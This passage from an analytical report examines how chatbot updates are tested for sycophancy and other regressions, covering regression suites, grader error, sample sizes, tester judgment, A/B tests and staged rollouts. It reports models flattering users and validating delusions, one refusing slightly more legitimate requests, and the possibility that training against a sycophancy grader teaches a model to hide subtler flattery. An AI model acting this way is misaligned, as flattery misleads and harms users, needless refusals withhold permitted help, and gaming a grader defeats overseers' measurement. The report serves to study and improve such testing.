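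The objection is strongest against a sorting rule that nobody checks. A company could pick some light-review changes at random, give them a full review, and count how often the light review missed a fault. Even if 30 audits found nothing, the true share of light-review changes with a missed fault could still be as high as about 10%. The company could learn more from a single serious miss, because it could look up which answer had kept the rating low and change the threshold.

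## Testing a candidate against the production model

In an offline evaluation, developers give the candidate and the production model the same prompts and compare their answers before any user sees the candidate. OpenAI had no such evaluation for sycophancy when it shipped the April 2025 update. Adding one helps only if the prompts bring out the fault, the grading is reliable, and there are enough prompts to tell a real change from chance.

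### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a collection of test prompts that a company keeps and runs on every candidate. Conversations that went wrong are an obvious source of prompts. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on real conversations in which users had flagged an error, with identifying details removed, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult prompts that test for disallowed content, which the company built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

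A test suite made only of the production model's failures favors the candidate. Suppose each version fails on 10% of all prompts, but only half of the prompts that one fails on also cause the other to fail. If the company collects 1,000 prompts on which the production model failed, the candidate will fail on about 500 of them and appear to fail half as often, even though the two versions have the same overall failure rate. The suite therefore also needs failures from other versions and a random sample of ordinary prompts.

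Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a separate set of test prompts for each kind of risk, such as "golden" questions with known answers for factual accuracy. For sycophancy, the most useful prompts come in pairs that differ only in the user's stated view. One prompt might ask whether a business plan is sound, while the other presents the same plan and adds that the user has just quit a job to pursue it. The tone of the answer can reasonably change, but the assessment of the plan should not. Sharma and colleagues used this method in 2023, asking models to comment on the same text for users who said they liked or disliked it.

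Testers can use pairs without knowing how good the plan is. But pairs don't reveal a model that flatters everyone, because such a model would praise the plan in both versions. Some plans should therefore have serious flaws that reviewers identified in advance.

Long conversations need their own tests, since GPT-4o's risk score in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues nearly tripled when it received the full conversation. A company can give both versions the same recorded conversation and compare their next answers. This comparison is controlled, but it misses faults that build up through the model's own replies. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI instead had simulated users respond to the model's replies, so each conversation could develop differently. These tests covered mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model.

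OpenAI measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 98.5% on mental health. If the remaining 1.5% were scattered at random, about a quarter of conversations with 20 messages from the model would contain at least one violation, but if they were concentrated in a few conversations, the share could be as low as 1.5%. Someone deciding whether to release the model would want to know which it was, so the share of conversations with a violation is worth reporting too.

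The suite should also cover the product's settings. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so reviewers should run the same prompts with memory off, with ordinary stored facts, and with notes that invite flattery, such as a note that the user believes they are a genius. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a slider, available to Plus and Pro users since August 2026, that sets how much effort ChatGPT puts into an answer. Reviewers should test at different effort levels, because a candidate that behaves well at high effort might not at low effort.

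### Checking the graders

People can't read thousands of answers for every candidate, so an AI model usually grades them. Its mistakes make regressions harder to detect. Suppose the true share of bad answers rises from 5% to 7%, and the grader catches 80% of bad answers but also flags 4% of good ones. The measured share then rises from 7.8% to 9.3%, so the 2-point difference shrinks to about 1.5 points. Detecting it takes more than twice as many prompts as it would with a grader that made no mistakes.

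It is worse if the grader treats the two versions differently. Suppose the candidate writes in a plainer style, and the grader now wrongly flags only 2% of its good answers. The candidate's measured share is then

0.8 × 7% + 0.02 × 93% ≈ 7.5%,

which is lower than the production model's 7.8%. The candidate is worse, but the test reports an improvement. This could easily happen with an update meant to reduce flattery, because a grader may take the absence of compliments for candor.

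Human reviewers should grade a random sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version produced them. The sample should include answers the automated grader passed as well as those it flagged, so that reviewers can find problems it missed. If reviewers disagree with the grader more often on one version than on the other, the company should correct the scores or replace the grader before comparing the versions. Reviewers can also disagree with one another, as OpenAI's clinicians did, so several people should read the difficult answers.

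The standard for judging a model can also change. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI published a new Model Spec that dropped most of its detailed style rules, according to Tom's Guide. If a company changes its grading rules to match, it has to grade the production model again under the new rules. Otherwise score differences caused by the new rules will look like differences between the candidate and the production model.

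Software errors can have the same effect. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI corrected its published HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had run the evaluation with the wrong configuration. Running both versions in the same batch with the same software protects against some of these errors, since a fault in the test would usually affect both.

### Two tests of sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments showed that people trust a flattering model more, also measured how often models take the user's side. In the study, which *Science* published in March 2026, they gave 11 models personal dilemmas and had an AI judge decide whether each answer endorsed what the user had done. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did, according to Tom's Guide. This increase is relative, so if people endorsed 40% of the actions, the models would endorse about 60%.

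One part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models endorsed the poster's behavior 51% of the time.

The test compares a model's answers with human verdicts, which are rarely available for personal advice. But the forum can be wrong, and models may have seen some of the posts in training. A model could also get a perfect score on the 2,000 posts by siding against every author, so a company testing an update should add posts whose authors the forum judged to be in the right, and measure how often each model sides with each group. Suppose the production model sides with 30% of the authors who were wrong and 90% of those who were right, while the candidate sides with 10% and 40%. The candidate flatters less but is worse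 at telling the two groups apart.

According to GPT-5's system card of August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could elicit a bad answer. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also graded a random sample of the fast model's answers to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

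The live results agree well with the offline drop of 64%, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to the test prompts. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same kind of grader scored the tests, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the flattery that grader detects and kept subtler forms. The test of Reddit posts would be a useful independent check, because OpenAI did not design it. The system card gives no score for HH, so it does not show whether this test would have caught the April update.

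A model with a low sycophancy score can still respond badly to people in distress. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Yet the August version handled most of OpenAI's mental health test conversations badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that reduced undesired answers by 65% to 80%.

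The March 2026 system card for GPT-5.3 Instant has no sycophancy score. The closest measure is a simulated test of emotional reliance, where the share of acceptable messages rose from 95.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant. A model can do well on this test and still be sycophantic, for example by praising a bad business plan.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the production model gives a bad answer to 5% of prompts and the candidate to 7%. With 100 prompts each, the expected counts are 5 and 7, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. The number of prompts needed per version is approximately

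n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' true rates of bad answers. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) at the 5% significance level.

| Rise in the share of bad answers | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% to 5.3% | 85,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Reviewers should therefore decide how large an increase in bad answers would block a release before they choose the number of prompts. A team that runs 430 prompts can reliably detect a doubling of bad answers but may miss smaller increases, so it has little basis for claiming that nothing changed.

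The formula assumes the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten independent prompts, because a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. The same is true of messages from one conversation. If a company simulates 200 conversations with 20 messages each from the model, it has 4,000 messages to grade. If messages in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, these carry only as much information as about 600 independent ones.

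Running the same prompts on both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed to compare them. Suppose both versions fail on the same 4% of prompts, the production model alone fails on another 1%, and the candidate alone fails on another 3%. The overall failure rates are 5% and 7%, but only the prompts on which the versions disagree show a difference between them. A test that uses this pairing needs about 780 prompts. The reduction is smaller when the versions fail on different prompts, which is more likely after a large change in training.

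The results for GPT-5.3 Instant show why test size matters. On prompts about graphic violence, 78.1% of its answers were acceptable, down 7.1 points from GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI said this drop had low statistical significance, but it treated a 6-point drop on sexual content as a regression. It did not say how many prompts it used for either category. If it compared independent samples at the usual 5% level, the graphic violence test had fewer than about 230 prompts. A test that small would miss a real 7-point drop at least half the time, so a nonsignificant result is only weak evidence that the model did not get worse.

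### False alarms and slow drift

A suite usually produces many scores. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, a candidate that is no worse than the production model still has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of at least one false alarm. (If the checks look for changes in either direction, about half of the false alarms will be apparent improvements.) A company that shipped every week would see at least one in about 33 weeks of the year, and its reviewers would probably begin to wave them through.

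Tightening the threshold for each check from 5% to 0.25% lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%. But detecting a rise from 5% to 7% then takes about 4,200 prompts per version, almost twice as many. The company can instead keep the 5% threshold and repeat any check that raises an alarm, using new prompts. A false alarm has only a 5% chance of recurring, so the overall rate is again about 5%, and the company needs extra prompts only after an alarm. However, requiring a second alarm makes it easier to miss a real regression. If each round has an 80% chance of detecting one, both rounds will detect it only 64% of the time. Using about 3,000 prompts per version in each round brings the combined chance back to roughly 80%.

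Reviewers should use judgment in applying this rule. If the candidate encourages suicide more often than the production model does, they should investigate even if the increase falls short of the threshold, because missing a real increase would be so harmful. It also helps to choose a few critical measures before seeing the results, or people will be tempted to decide afterwards which failures were important.

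Small regressions can also accumulate without any check failing. Suppose each update raises the share of bad answers by 0.3 points over the version it replaces. A test with 2,200 prompts per version has only about a 7% chance of flagging that rise, barely above its chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. After 20 such updates, a share that started at 5% would reach 11%.

The solution is to compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the production model. In this example, the total rise passes 2 points after seven updates, and a test with the same 2,200 prompts would then probably detect it. The company must have reason to trust the older version. GG, for example, would have been a poor choice for measuring flattery.

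OpenAI's results for GPT-5.1 Instant show that comparing a candidate with an older version can reveal declines that a comparison with the production model misses. On graphic violence, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.9%, GPT-5.2 Instant 85.2% and GPT-5.3 Instant 78.1%. If each version had answered 200 independent prompts, neither update's drop would be significant at the 5% level, but the total drop of 10.8 points would be. On hateful abuse, comparing GPT-5.3 Instant only with its predecessor would have shown a small gain, from 85.1% to 86.8%, even though it scored 9.1 points below GPT-5.1 Instant.

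A fixed version of the model has to stay available for testing after users lose access to it. OpenAI generally retires models that are "two generations back" to free computing capacity, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), but keeping the weights for occasional tests costs far less than serving the model to the public. Old published scores are a poor substitute because, as OpenAI warns, its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from those it published at launch.

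### Why the merged candidate needs its own test

Small regressions can add up within one update too. Suppose five teams each contribute a change that alone raises the share of bad answers from 5% to 5.5%. A test with 2,200 prompts has about an 11% chance of flagging each change on its own. If the effects add up, the merged candidate gives 7.5% bad answers, and the same test would detect the rise more than 90% of the time. If the changes also interact, as OpenAI thinks its changes did in April 2025, the share may be higher than 7.5%.

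The final test should use the exact weights, system prompt and settings that the company plans to release. If someone edits the prompt afterwards to fix a fault, the earlier results no longer apply to the product, so the company has to rerun the test suite.

### Correcting a preachy model

A test suite built from old failures gives a candidate a higher score for avoiding them, even if it overcorrects. Users had complained that GPT-5.2 was preachy. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, which it had designed to give fewer needless caveats and conversational dead ends. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) that the update addressed user feedback on tone, relevance and flow, and that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks".

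Some of the side effects did show up on the Production Benchmarks, where acceptable answers fell from 92.6% to 86.6% for sexual content and from 92.3% to 89.5% for self-harm. Results in simulated conversations about self-harm also fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.1%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users received a bad answer.

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and its Consensus version scores answers on a narrower set of criteria. The overall Consensus score fell only slightly, from 95.8% to 95.3%, but the average hid the most worrying result. GPT-5.3 Instant did 10.1 points worse on emergency triage, especially on when to ask for more context before referring someone for care.

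The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Instant less preachy by making it less careful. The model was 4.4 points better at asking for important missing information and 4.0 points better at expressing uncertainty that no further information could resolve. Its rate of acceptable answers to requests about nonviolent crime also rose from 83.2% to 92.1%. OpenAI may have removed some useful caution along with the lecturing, but its figures don't isolate the effect of the change in tone.

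Average scores also call for some caution because they depend on how the categories are weighted. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant did better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant on disallowed content. A plain average of the eight categories in its table gives 90.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 90.9% for GPT-5.1 Instant, so the company presumably didn't weight them equally. The large gain on nonviolent crime offsets losses in other categories, and whether it should depends on how serious each kind of failure is.

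In live testing, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Both results could be correct, because a weakness on rare, difficult conversations may hardly affect ordinary traffic. Thirteen days after the release, OpenAI updated the model again to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI did not say in the release note whether the habit was new in GPT-5.3 Instant. Running the same prompts on GPT-5.2 Instant and counting the phrases would have shown whether it was.

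Tests for overcorrection should mirror the tests for the original fault. If some prompts check that the model doesn't lecture a user about a harmless request, others should contain a real danger that calls for a warning. Prompts in which the user is wrong need counterparts in which the user is right, so that a model can't pass by always disagreeing. A model can also become too cautious. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2026, better resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards but refused slightly more legitimate requests in tests with difficult prompts, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

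### The GPT-6 Luna update

The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026, meant to make the model's replies briefer and less flattering, may also have overcorrected. In an addendum to the model's system card, which Infobae summarized, OpenAI reported more factual errors on all six of its measures.

If the update had not affected accuracy and the six measures were independent, the chance of all six getting worse would be only 1 in 64. The measures probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a decline than that figure suggests. OpenAI showed the error rates in a chart but gave no exact figures in the text, so it is hard to say how much worse the model became.

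The health results are more precise. The table shows them alongside those for the March update and compares each model's scores with those of the version it replaced.

| Measure | GPT-5.3 Instant (3 March) | GPT-6 Luna (29 October) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −1.3 points | −2.2 points |
| HealthBench Hard | −0.9 points | −4.4 points |
| HealthBench Consensus | −0.5 points | −1.7 points |
| Average answer length | +2% | −12% |

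The drops are larger for GPT-6 Luna on all three tests, though the columns are not strictly comparable because OpenAI adjusted Luna's HealthBench score for length. Luna's Consensus score fell only from 95.0 to 93.3, but its shortfall from a perfect score grew by about a third, from 5.0 to 6.7. Its HealthBench Professional score fell 0.8 points to 47.4.

Luna's score on MentalHealthBench fell by about 3 points, a result that is harder to dismiss as a problem with a few medical facts. OpenAI had published the test in September, after developing it with more than 80 licensed experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies, while people also ask chatbots about everyday stress and difficult relationships. Less flattery ought to help in these conversations, so the lower score suggests that the update also removed something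 useful.

Brevity may have lowered the HealthBench score, since a shorter answer may leave out a warning or a follow-up question that the graders were looking for. But the score fell even with the length adjustment, which presumably reduces the advantage of longer answers. Brevity alone also doesn't easily explain the factual errors, since a shorter answer usually makes fewer claims that could be wrong. OpenAI could separate the causes by training one version only to be brief and another only to flatter less, then running both through the same tests.

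OpenAI's tests did detect the loss of accuracy, which is an improvement on April 2025. The company published no matching result for flattery, although it had reported a sycophancy score for GPT-5 fourteen months earlier. A cut in flattery from 15% of answers to 5% might justify a small loss of accuracy, but a cut from 5% to 4% probably would not.

A test suite for this update should also have included requests that need a long answer, such as a comparison of several treatments. TechRadar reported that some Reddit users called GPT-6 "horrendous with its over-summarizations". Those users may have been using a different GPT-6 model, and a few complaints don't establish how common the problem was. But over-summarizing is the fault that an instruction to be brief is most likely to cause. A few hundred paired prompts, half needing a short answer and half a long one, would show whether Luna had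 it.

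## Expert testers, live experiments and the decision to ship

Offline tests measure only the faults that someone thought to look for. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the HH update, but the company shipped it because users in the A/B test liked it. A company can learn more from both expert testers and live experiments than OpenAI did. It also needs to decide in advance what to do when the two conflict.

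### What testers can notice

A fixed test sends every candidate the same prompts and scores the answers against criteria written in advance, but a tester can follow up. If the model praises her business plan, she can reveal a serious flaw and see whether the model changes its assessment. She can also notice a pattern across a whole conversation, such as a compliment at the start of every reply, which an automated grader could miss if it scores one reply at a time. OpenAI says this kind of testing involves "judgment and taste".

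Testers are much less useful for finding rare faults. Suppose ten testers each have 40 conversations with a candidate model. If a fault appears in one conversation in 50, each tester has about a 55% chance of seeing it, and the group will almost certainly find it. If it appears in one conversation in 10,000, the whole group has only a 4% chance of finding it.

Testers aren't typical users. Lambert suggested that AI companies can miss faults in the default model because many of their staff use cleverly written prompts or other versions of the model. Testers should therefore spend part of their time playing ordinary users on the default settings. For example, a tester could play someone who has argued with their sister and wants to hear that it was the sister's fault.

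### Making their judgment usable

A blind comparison can turn a vague impression of a candidate model into a count. Each tester talks to the candidate and the production model without knowing which is which, then picks the more flattering one. If the two were equally flattering, at least nine of ten testers would pick the candidate only about 1% of the time.

Some testers will recognize the candidate by its style, so the company should also ask them to guess which model is new. If most guess correctly, the comparison was not really blind. The company should also use the production model as both models in some sessions. Any fault that testers report in only one of them is a false alarm, which shows how readily they imagine differences.

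Testers should write down their concerns before they see any scores or talk to one another. A useful note includes the conversation, what the model did wrong, how serious it was and which part of the Model Spec it violated. A team can turn a note like "It praised six of eight weak business plans before mentioning a flaw" into a set of test prompts the same afternoon. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to value hands-on testing more "before making a model available to any of our users", which would put this testing before the A/B test. Testers would then have no positive user results that might lead them to play down a doubt.

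The company should count how many testers raised the same concern independently. Five people who agree in a chat channel may all be repeating what the first one wrote.

It should also keep a record of each tester's past hits and false alarms. Suppose 10% of candidates have a serious fault that the offline tests missed, and a tester objects to 60% of those candidates and 15% of the sound ones. After one objection, the probability of a fault is

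(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 31%.

If two such testers both object, it is 64%, and if three do, 88%, provided their errors are independent.

Building such a record takes a long time. If five faulty candidates came up in a year and a tester caught three, her true hit rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A company that blocks a candidate also never learns from users whether the objection was right. Companies can build the record faster by secretly adding versions with known faults to the blind comparisons. HH would be an obvious choice for OpenAI, if it still has the weights.

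### Volunteers

OpenAI promised an opt-in "alpha" phase, which would add volunteer testers. Thousands of volunteers will try things that a dozen employees would not think of. But people who sign up probably use the product heavily and like new features, and someone in a crisis is less likely to join.

This can make a fault look rarer than it is. Suppose 10% of ordinary conversations are about personal matters and the candidate flatters the user in 20% of those, so the fault affects 2% of all conversations. If only 2% of the volunteers' conversations are personal, it affects 0.4% of theirs. The company can correct for the different mix of topics by giving personal conversations more weight, but the volunteers may also talk about personal matters differently from other people.

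Volunteers also know they are trying something new, which may bias their opinions. The company can reduce this effect by giving half of them the production model without telling anyone who has which model. The comparison is then fair, but its results may not apply to users who wouldn't volunteer.

Early testers' approval is weak evidence. In its release note for GG, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that early testers thought the model better understood "the implied intent behind their prompts". A month later, Altman complained that GG flattered people too much. OpenAI did not say who the testers were, and they may have been right that the model understood intent better. Early testers are most useful for finding specific faults, which the company can then reproduce and count in other tests.

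### Designing the live experiment

In an A/B test, the company should randomly assign users, not conversations, to model versions. A user who switched between versions would carry stored memories and old answers from one to the other, making the versions harder to compare.

The main measure should reflect the purpose of the update. If the aim is shorter answers, the company could measure how often people get what they need without asking again. The main measure should not also have been a training reward.

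Guardrail metrics track problems that must not get worse, such as flattery, factual errors and bad answers to people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports grading live answers for sycophancy, which is a good example because the grade can count against a model that users like.

A guardrail needs a stricter rule than "no significant difference", because a small test rarely detects a real difference. The company should decide how much worsening it would accept and require the test to rule out anything larger. Suppose it would accept a rise of 1 percentage point in flattering answers. It grades 2,000 answers from each version and finds that 5.0% are flattering for the production model and 5.4% for the candidate. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.0 to +1.8 points, so the candidate does not pass. With 20,000 answers from each version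 and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 0 to 0.8 points, and the candidate would pass.

A test should run for at least a full week, because people use chatbots differently at work and on weekends. Two or three weeks would be better for effects that build up, such as the growing sense of being understood that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

The company should also set the end date in advance. A team that checks the main measure daily for ten days and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false positive, not 5%. But the team should stop as soon as it sees signs of serious harm.

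### A harm that affects 0.07% of users

Suppose an update raises the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% to 0.105%. The company tests the update on one group of users while an equally large group keeps the production model.

| Users in each group | Expected cases with the production model | Expected cases with the candidate |
|---|---|---|
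| 10,000 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 5 million | 3,500 | 5,250 |

With 10,000 users in each group, a comparison would detect the rise only about 13% of the time. Even if nothing had changed, about a third of groups that size would have 4 cases or fewer, or 10 or more. With 5 million in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 160 cases, so a gap of 1,750 would be unmistakable.

But the company would see that gap only if it counted the cases. If it looked only at thumbs ratings, the update could look like a success even with the same 5 million users. A live test can therefore fail because it has too few users or because it uses the wrong measure, and adding users helps only with the first problem.

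To count the cases, the company needs an automated detector to search all the conversations in both groups. OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages, which is enough to measure common flattery, would contain about one such message. The detector will make mistakes. In the earlier example of a detector whose flags were mostly false, a 50% rise in true cases would increase the number of flagged users only from 3,500 to about 4,100, but the increase would still be clear with 5 million people in each group.

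In this example, a test that large would also cause 1,750 more people a week to show signs of psychosis or mania. The groups of 112,000 calculated earlier would usually be enough to detect the same rise, with only about 39 additional cases. The group should therefore be no larger than the company needs to detect the smallest increase it would refuse to accept, and ideally the company should find dangerous faults in simulated conversations first.

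### When the evidence conflicts

OpenAI faced such a conflict in August 2026, when it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with a chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a statistically significant regression in simulated conversations about self-harm, but live experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It had made much the same promise about GPT-5.3 Instant in March, but didn't say in its discussion of the August results what that earlier investigation found.

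The decision to ship may have been right, because holding the new model back would have left users with more false answers. Its factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, including on difficult medical and legal questions. But OpenAI did not report how many users or relevant conversations the live experiments covered, so outsiders can't tell whether they showed "no increase" because the model was safe in ordinary use or because the test was too small.

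The company's desire to launch would influence such decisions less if it wrote the rules before seeing the results. It should set a limit on how much worse each guardrail metric can get, and a candidate that exceeds any limit should not ship, however well it does on the main measure. Anyone who wants to change a limit later should have to explain why in writing.

Developers should also settle the standard for good behavior before testing. According to Releasebot, OpenAI's notes date the Model Spec revision that dropped most of the detailed style guidance to 29 October 2026, the same day as the GPT-6 Luna update. Tom's Guide appears to date it to 14 October. OpenAI may have used the new rules internally for weeks, but outsiders can't tell which version its reviewers applied.

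When testers object but the metrics look good, the best first response is usually to delay the release briefly. The company can turn the testers' written concerns into a few hundred paired prompts and run them on both versions. If the fault shows up, the company stops the release; otherwise, it can usually go ahead and keep the objection on record.

Sometimes the targeted test will be inconclusive, perhaps because the fault appears only in long conversations. The person responsible for the model's behavior should then be able to veto the release without a number to justify it. The veto could lapse after two weeks unless someone finds more evidence of the fault, so that one person's taste can't block an update indefinitely.

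How many objections should trigger a delay depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a company reviews 50 candidates a year, 5 of which have a serious fault, and uses five independent testers with the hit and false alarm rates given earlier.

| Objections needed for a delay | Faulty candidates delayed, out of 5 | Sound candidates delayed, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
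| 3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

Acting on a single objection would delay more than half of the sound candidates, and managers would soon stop taking objections seriously. Requiring three would let through about one in three faulty candidates. Two seems a reasonable threshold here, though it would cause about seven unnecessary delays a year. Real testers tend to share blind spots, so the true figures would be somewhat worse. If even one tester alleges grave harm, such as a candidate encouraging suicide, the release should be delayed.

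In the example, a lone objection is wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Lambert quoted Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right", but that is too strong as a rule for shipping models. A delay can still be worthwhile. If a targeted test would catch 80% of real faults, a 31% chance of a fault justifies a delay whenever shipping the fault would do more than about four times as much harm as waiting. Waiting a few days for a slightly better writing style does little harm. Waiting does more harm when the update fixes dangerous medical errors, and the company could then shorten the delay or ship that fix separately.

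A named person whose own targets don't depend on daily use should sign the final decision and briefly state the evidence on both sides and the reason for the choice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, "management" approved HH to prioritize engagement metrics. If that is right, the people who benefited from a good A/B result also judged whether it was good enough. A signature wouldn't prevent a bad decision, but it would show afterwards who had known about the testers' doubts.

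### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

OpenAI's later system cards and release notes give a mixed picture of the commitments it made in May 2025.

| Commitment | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Treat behavior as a reason to block a launch | More behavior tests, but no confirmed case of a launch blocked by testers' doubts |
| Opt-in alpha phase in some cases | No confirmed example |
| More weight on hands-on testing | Unclear |
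| Better offline and live tests | Clear progress |
| Better measurement of whether models follow the Model Spec | Progress on mental health, unclear overall |
| Announce updates and explain their known limitations | Partly kept |

The clearest progress is in testing. OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy both offline and in live traffic. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases. In August 2026 it introduced separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) has sections on simulated mental health conversations and on cases users had flagged.

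It is harder to tell whether a bad result on these tests can stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 with statistically significant regressions on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Its researchers had judged the sexual content low in severity, and the company promised improvements in both categories. It also released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the self-harm result and GPT-6 Luna despite more factual errors. These releases don't break OpenAI's commitment, because it promised to weigh behavior in each launch decision but did not promise to block every regression. The public would not normally learn about a blocked candidate, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that OpenAI has never blocked a launch over behavior.

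As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI had not mentioned an alpha phase for any chat update in its model notes, though it could have run one without logging it. The limited release described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) was different because ordinary users could not opt in. OpenAI gave the models to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government.

At first OpenAI explained the known limitations of its updates. Two June 2025 notes, on voice mode and the reasoning model o3-pro, have sections on limitations. The notes on five updates to its Instant models between January and May 2026 have no such section, although one mentions that an editing feature called canvas would no longer be available.

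The note of 29 October 2026 also lists only the benefits of the Luna update. The rise in factual errors appears in the system card addendum that Infobae summarized, a technical document that few users of the free plan are likely to open. Sometimes the results are published after the update. OpenAI changed GPT-5's handling of distress on 3 October 2025 and published the system card addendum on that change 24 days later.

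OpenAI promised to give its testers more weight, while Anthropic, after the Claude Code faults of early 2026, promised that more of its employees would use the exact public version. A company needs to do both, since testers can't help if they have the wrong version or if nobody acts on what they find. The evidence here comes almost entirely from OpenAI, with one case from Anthropic, and doesn't show how Google decides whether to ship an update to its Gemini chatbot.

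## Releasing in stages, monitoring and rolling back

Even careful review will miss some faults, and the way a company releases an update determines how many people those faults reach. In a staged rollout, the company gives the update to a small share of users, waits, and checks the results before giving it to more. Everyone else keeps the production model.

### Stages and waiting times

Many software companies release new versions in stages. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes the process at Microsoft, where engineers call each group of users a ring. The first ring or two typically consist of employees. Up to three rings of outside users follow, and then everyone gets the new version.

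Traditionally, engineers read users' comments and watched figures such as the crash rate in each ring. But these figures also change with weekends and holidays, so this monitoring reliably detects only large changes, perhaps 10% or more. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend running an A/B test inside every ring. Weekends and holidays then affect both groups equally, and the comparison can often detect changes of less than 1%.

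They found no natural answer to how long an update should stay in each ring. A company can calculate how much data it needs, but for a product as large as ChatGPT, 1% of users would supply enough for most measures within a day or so. The wait depends more on how long a fault takes to appear and how quickly the company can grade conversations. After an A/B test of a week or more, a first stage of two days seems reasonable, because it mainly has to catch large faults that the test missed or that engineers introduced while preparing the final version.

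### How much exposure small stages prevent

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If all of them used it every day, releasing a faulty update to everyone for three days would cause

500 million × 3 = 1,500 million user-days

of exposure. Releasing it to 1% of them for two days would cause 5 million × 2 = 10 million, which is 150 times less. Both figures are upper limits, because many weekly users don't come back every day, but the ratio stays the same as long as the 1% are typical users.

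Later stages add exposure quickly, as this invented schedule shows.

| Share of users | Days | User-days in this stage | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 10% | 3 | 150 million | 160 million |
| 50% | 2 | 500 million | 660 million |

Suppose the company catches half of its faulty updates at the end of the 1% stage, 40% at the end of the 10% stage and the remaining 10% at the end of the 50% stage. The average exposure is then 135 million user-days, about an eleventh of what a three-day full release would cause. Nearly half of that average comes from the one faulty update in ten that reaches the 50% stage, so the check before that stage deserves the most care.

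Most of this benefit disappears if the harm takes weeks to appear. If it took three weeks of use, the schedule above would have released the update to everyone two weeks before the harm appeared in the first group. By the time it appeared, the total would be about 7,700 million user-days.

Keeping the update at 1% for three weeks would limit exposure to 105 million user-days, but it would also delay any improvements and hold up later updates. To avoid most of this delay, the company could release the update and leave a random 1% of users on the old version for another month or two. This doesn't protect the other 99%, but it gives the company a comparison group when slow effects begin to appear.

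Ten million people exposed for one day also count as the same number of user-days as one million exposed for ten. For a harm that builds up, the longer exposure is probably worse. The company should therefore choose a new 1% of users for each update, so that the same people don't receive every fault first.

### Checking the results repeatedly

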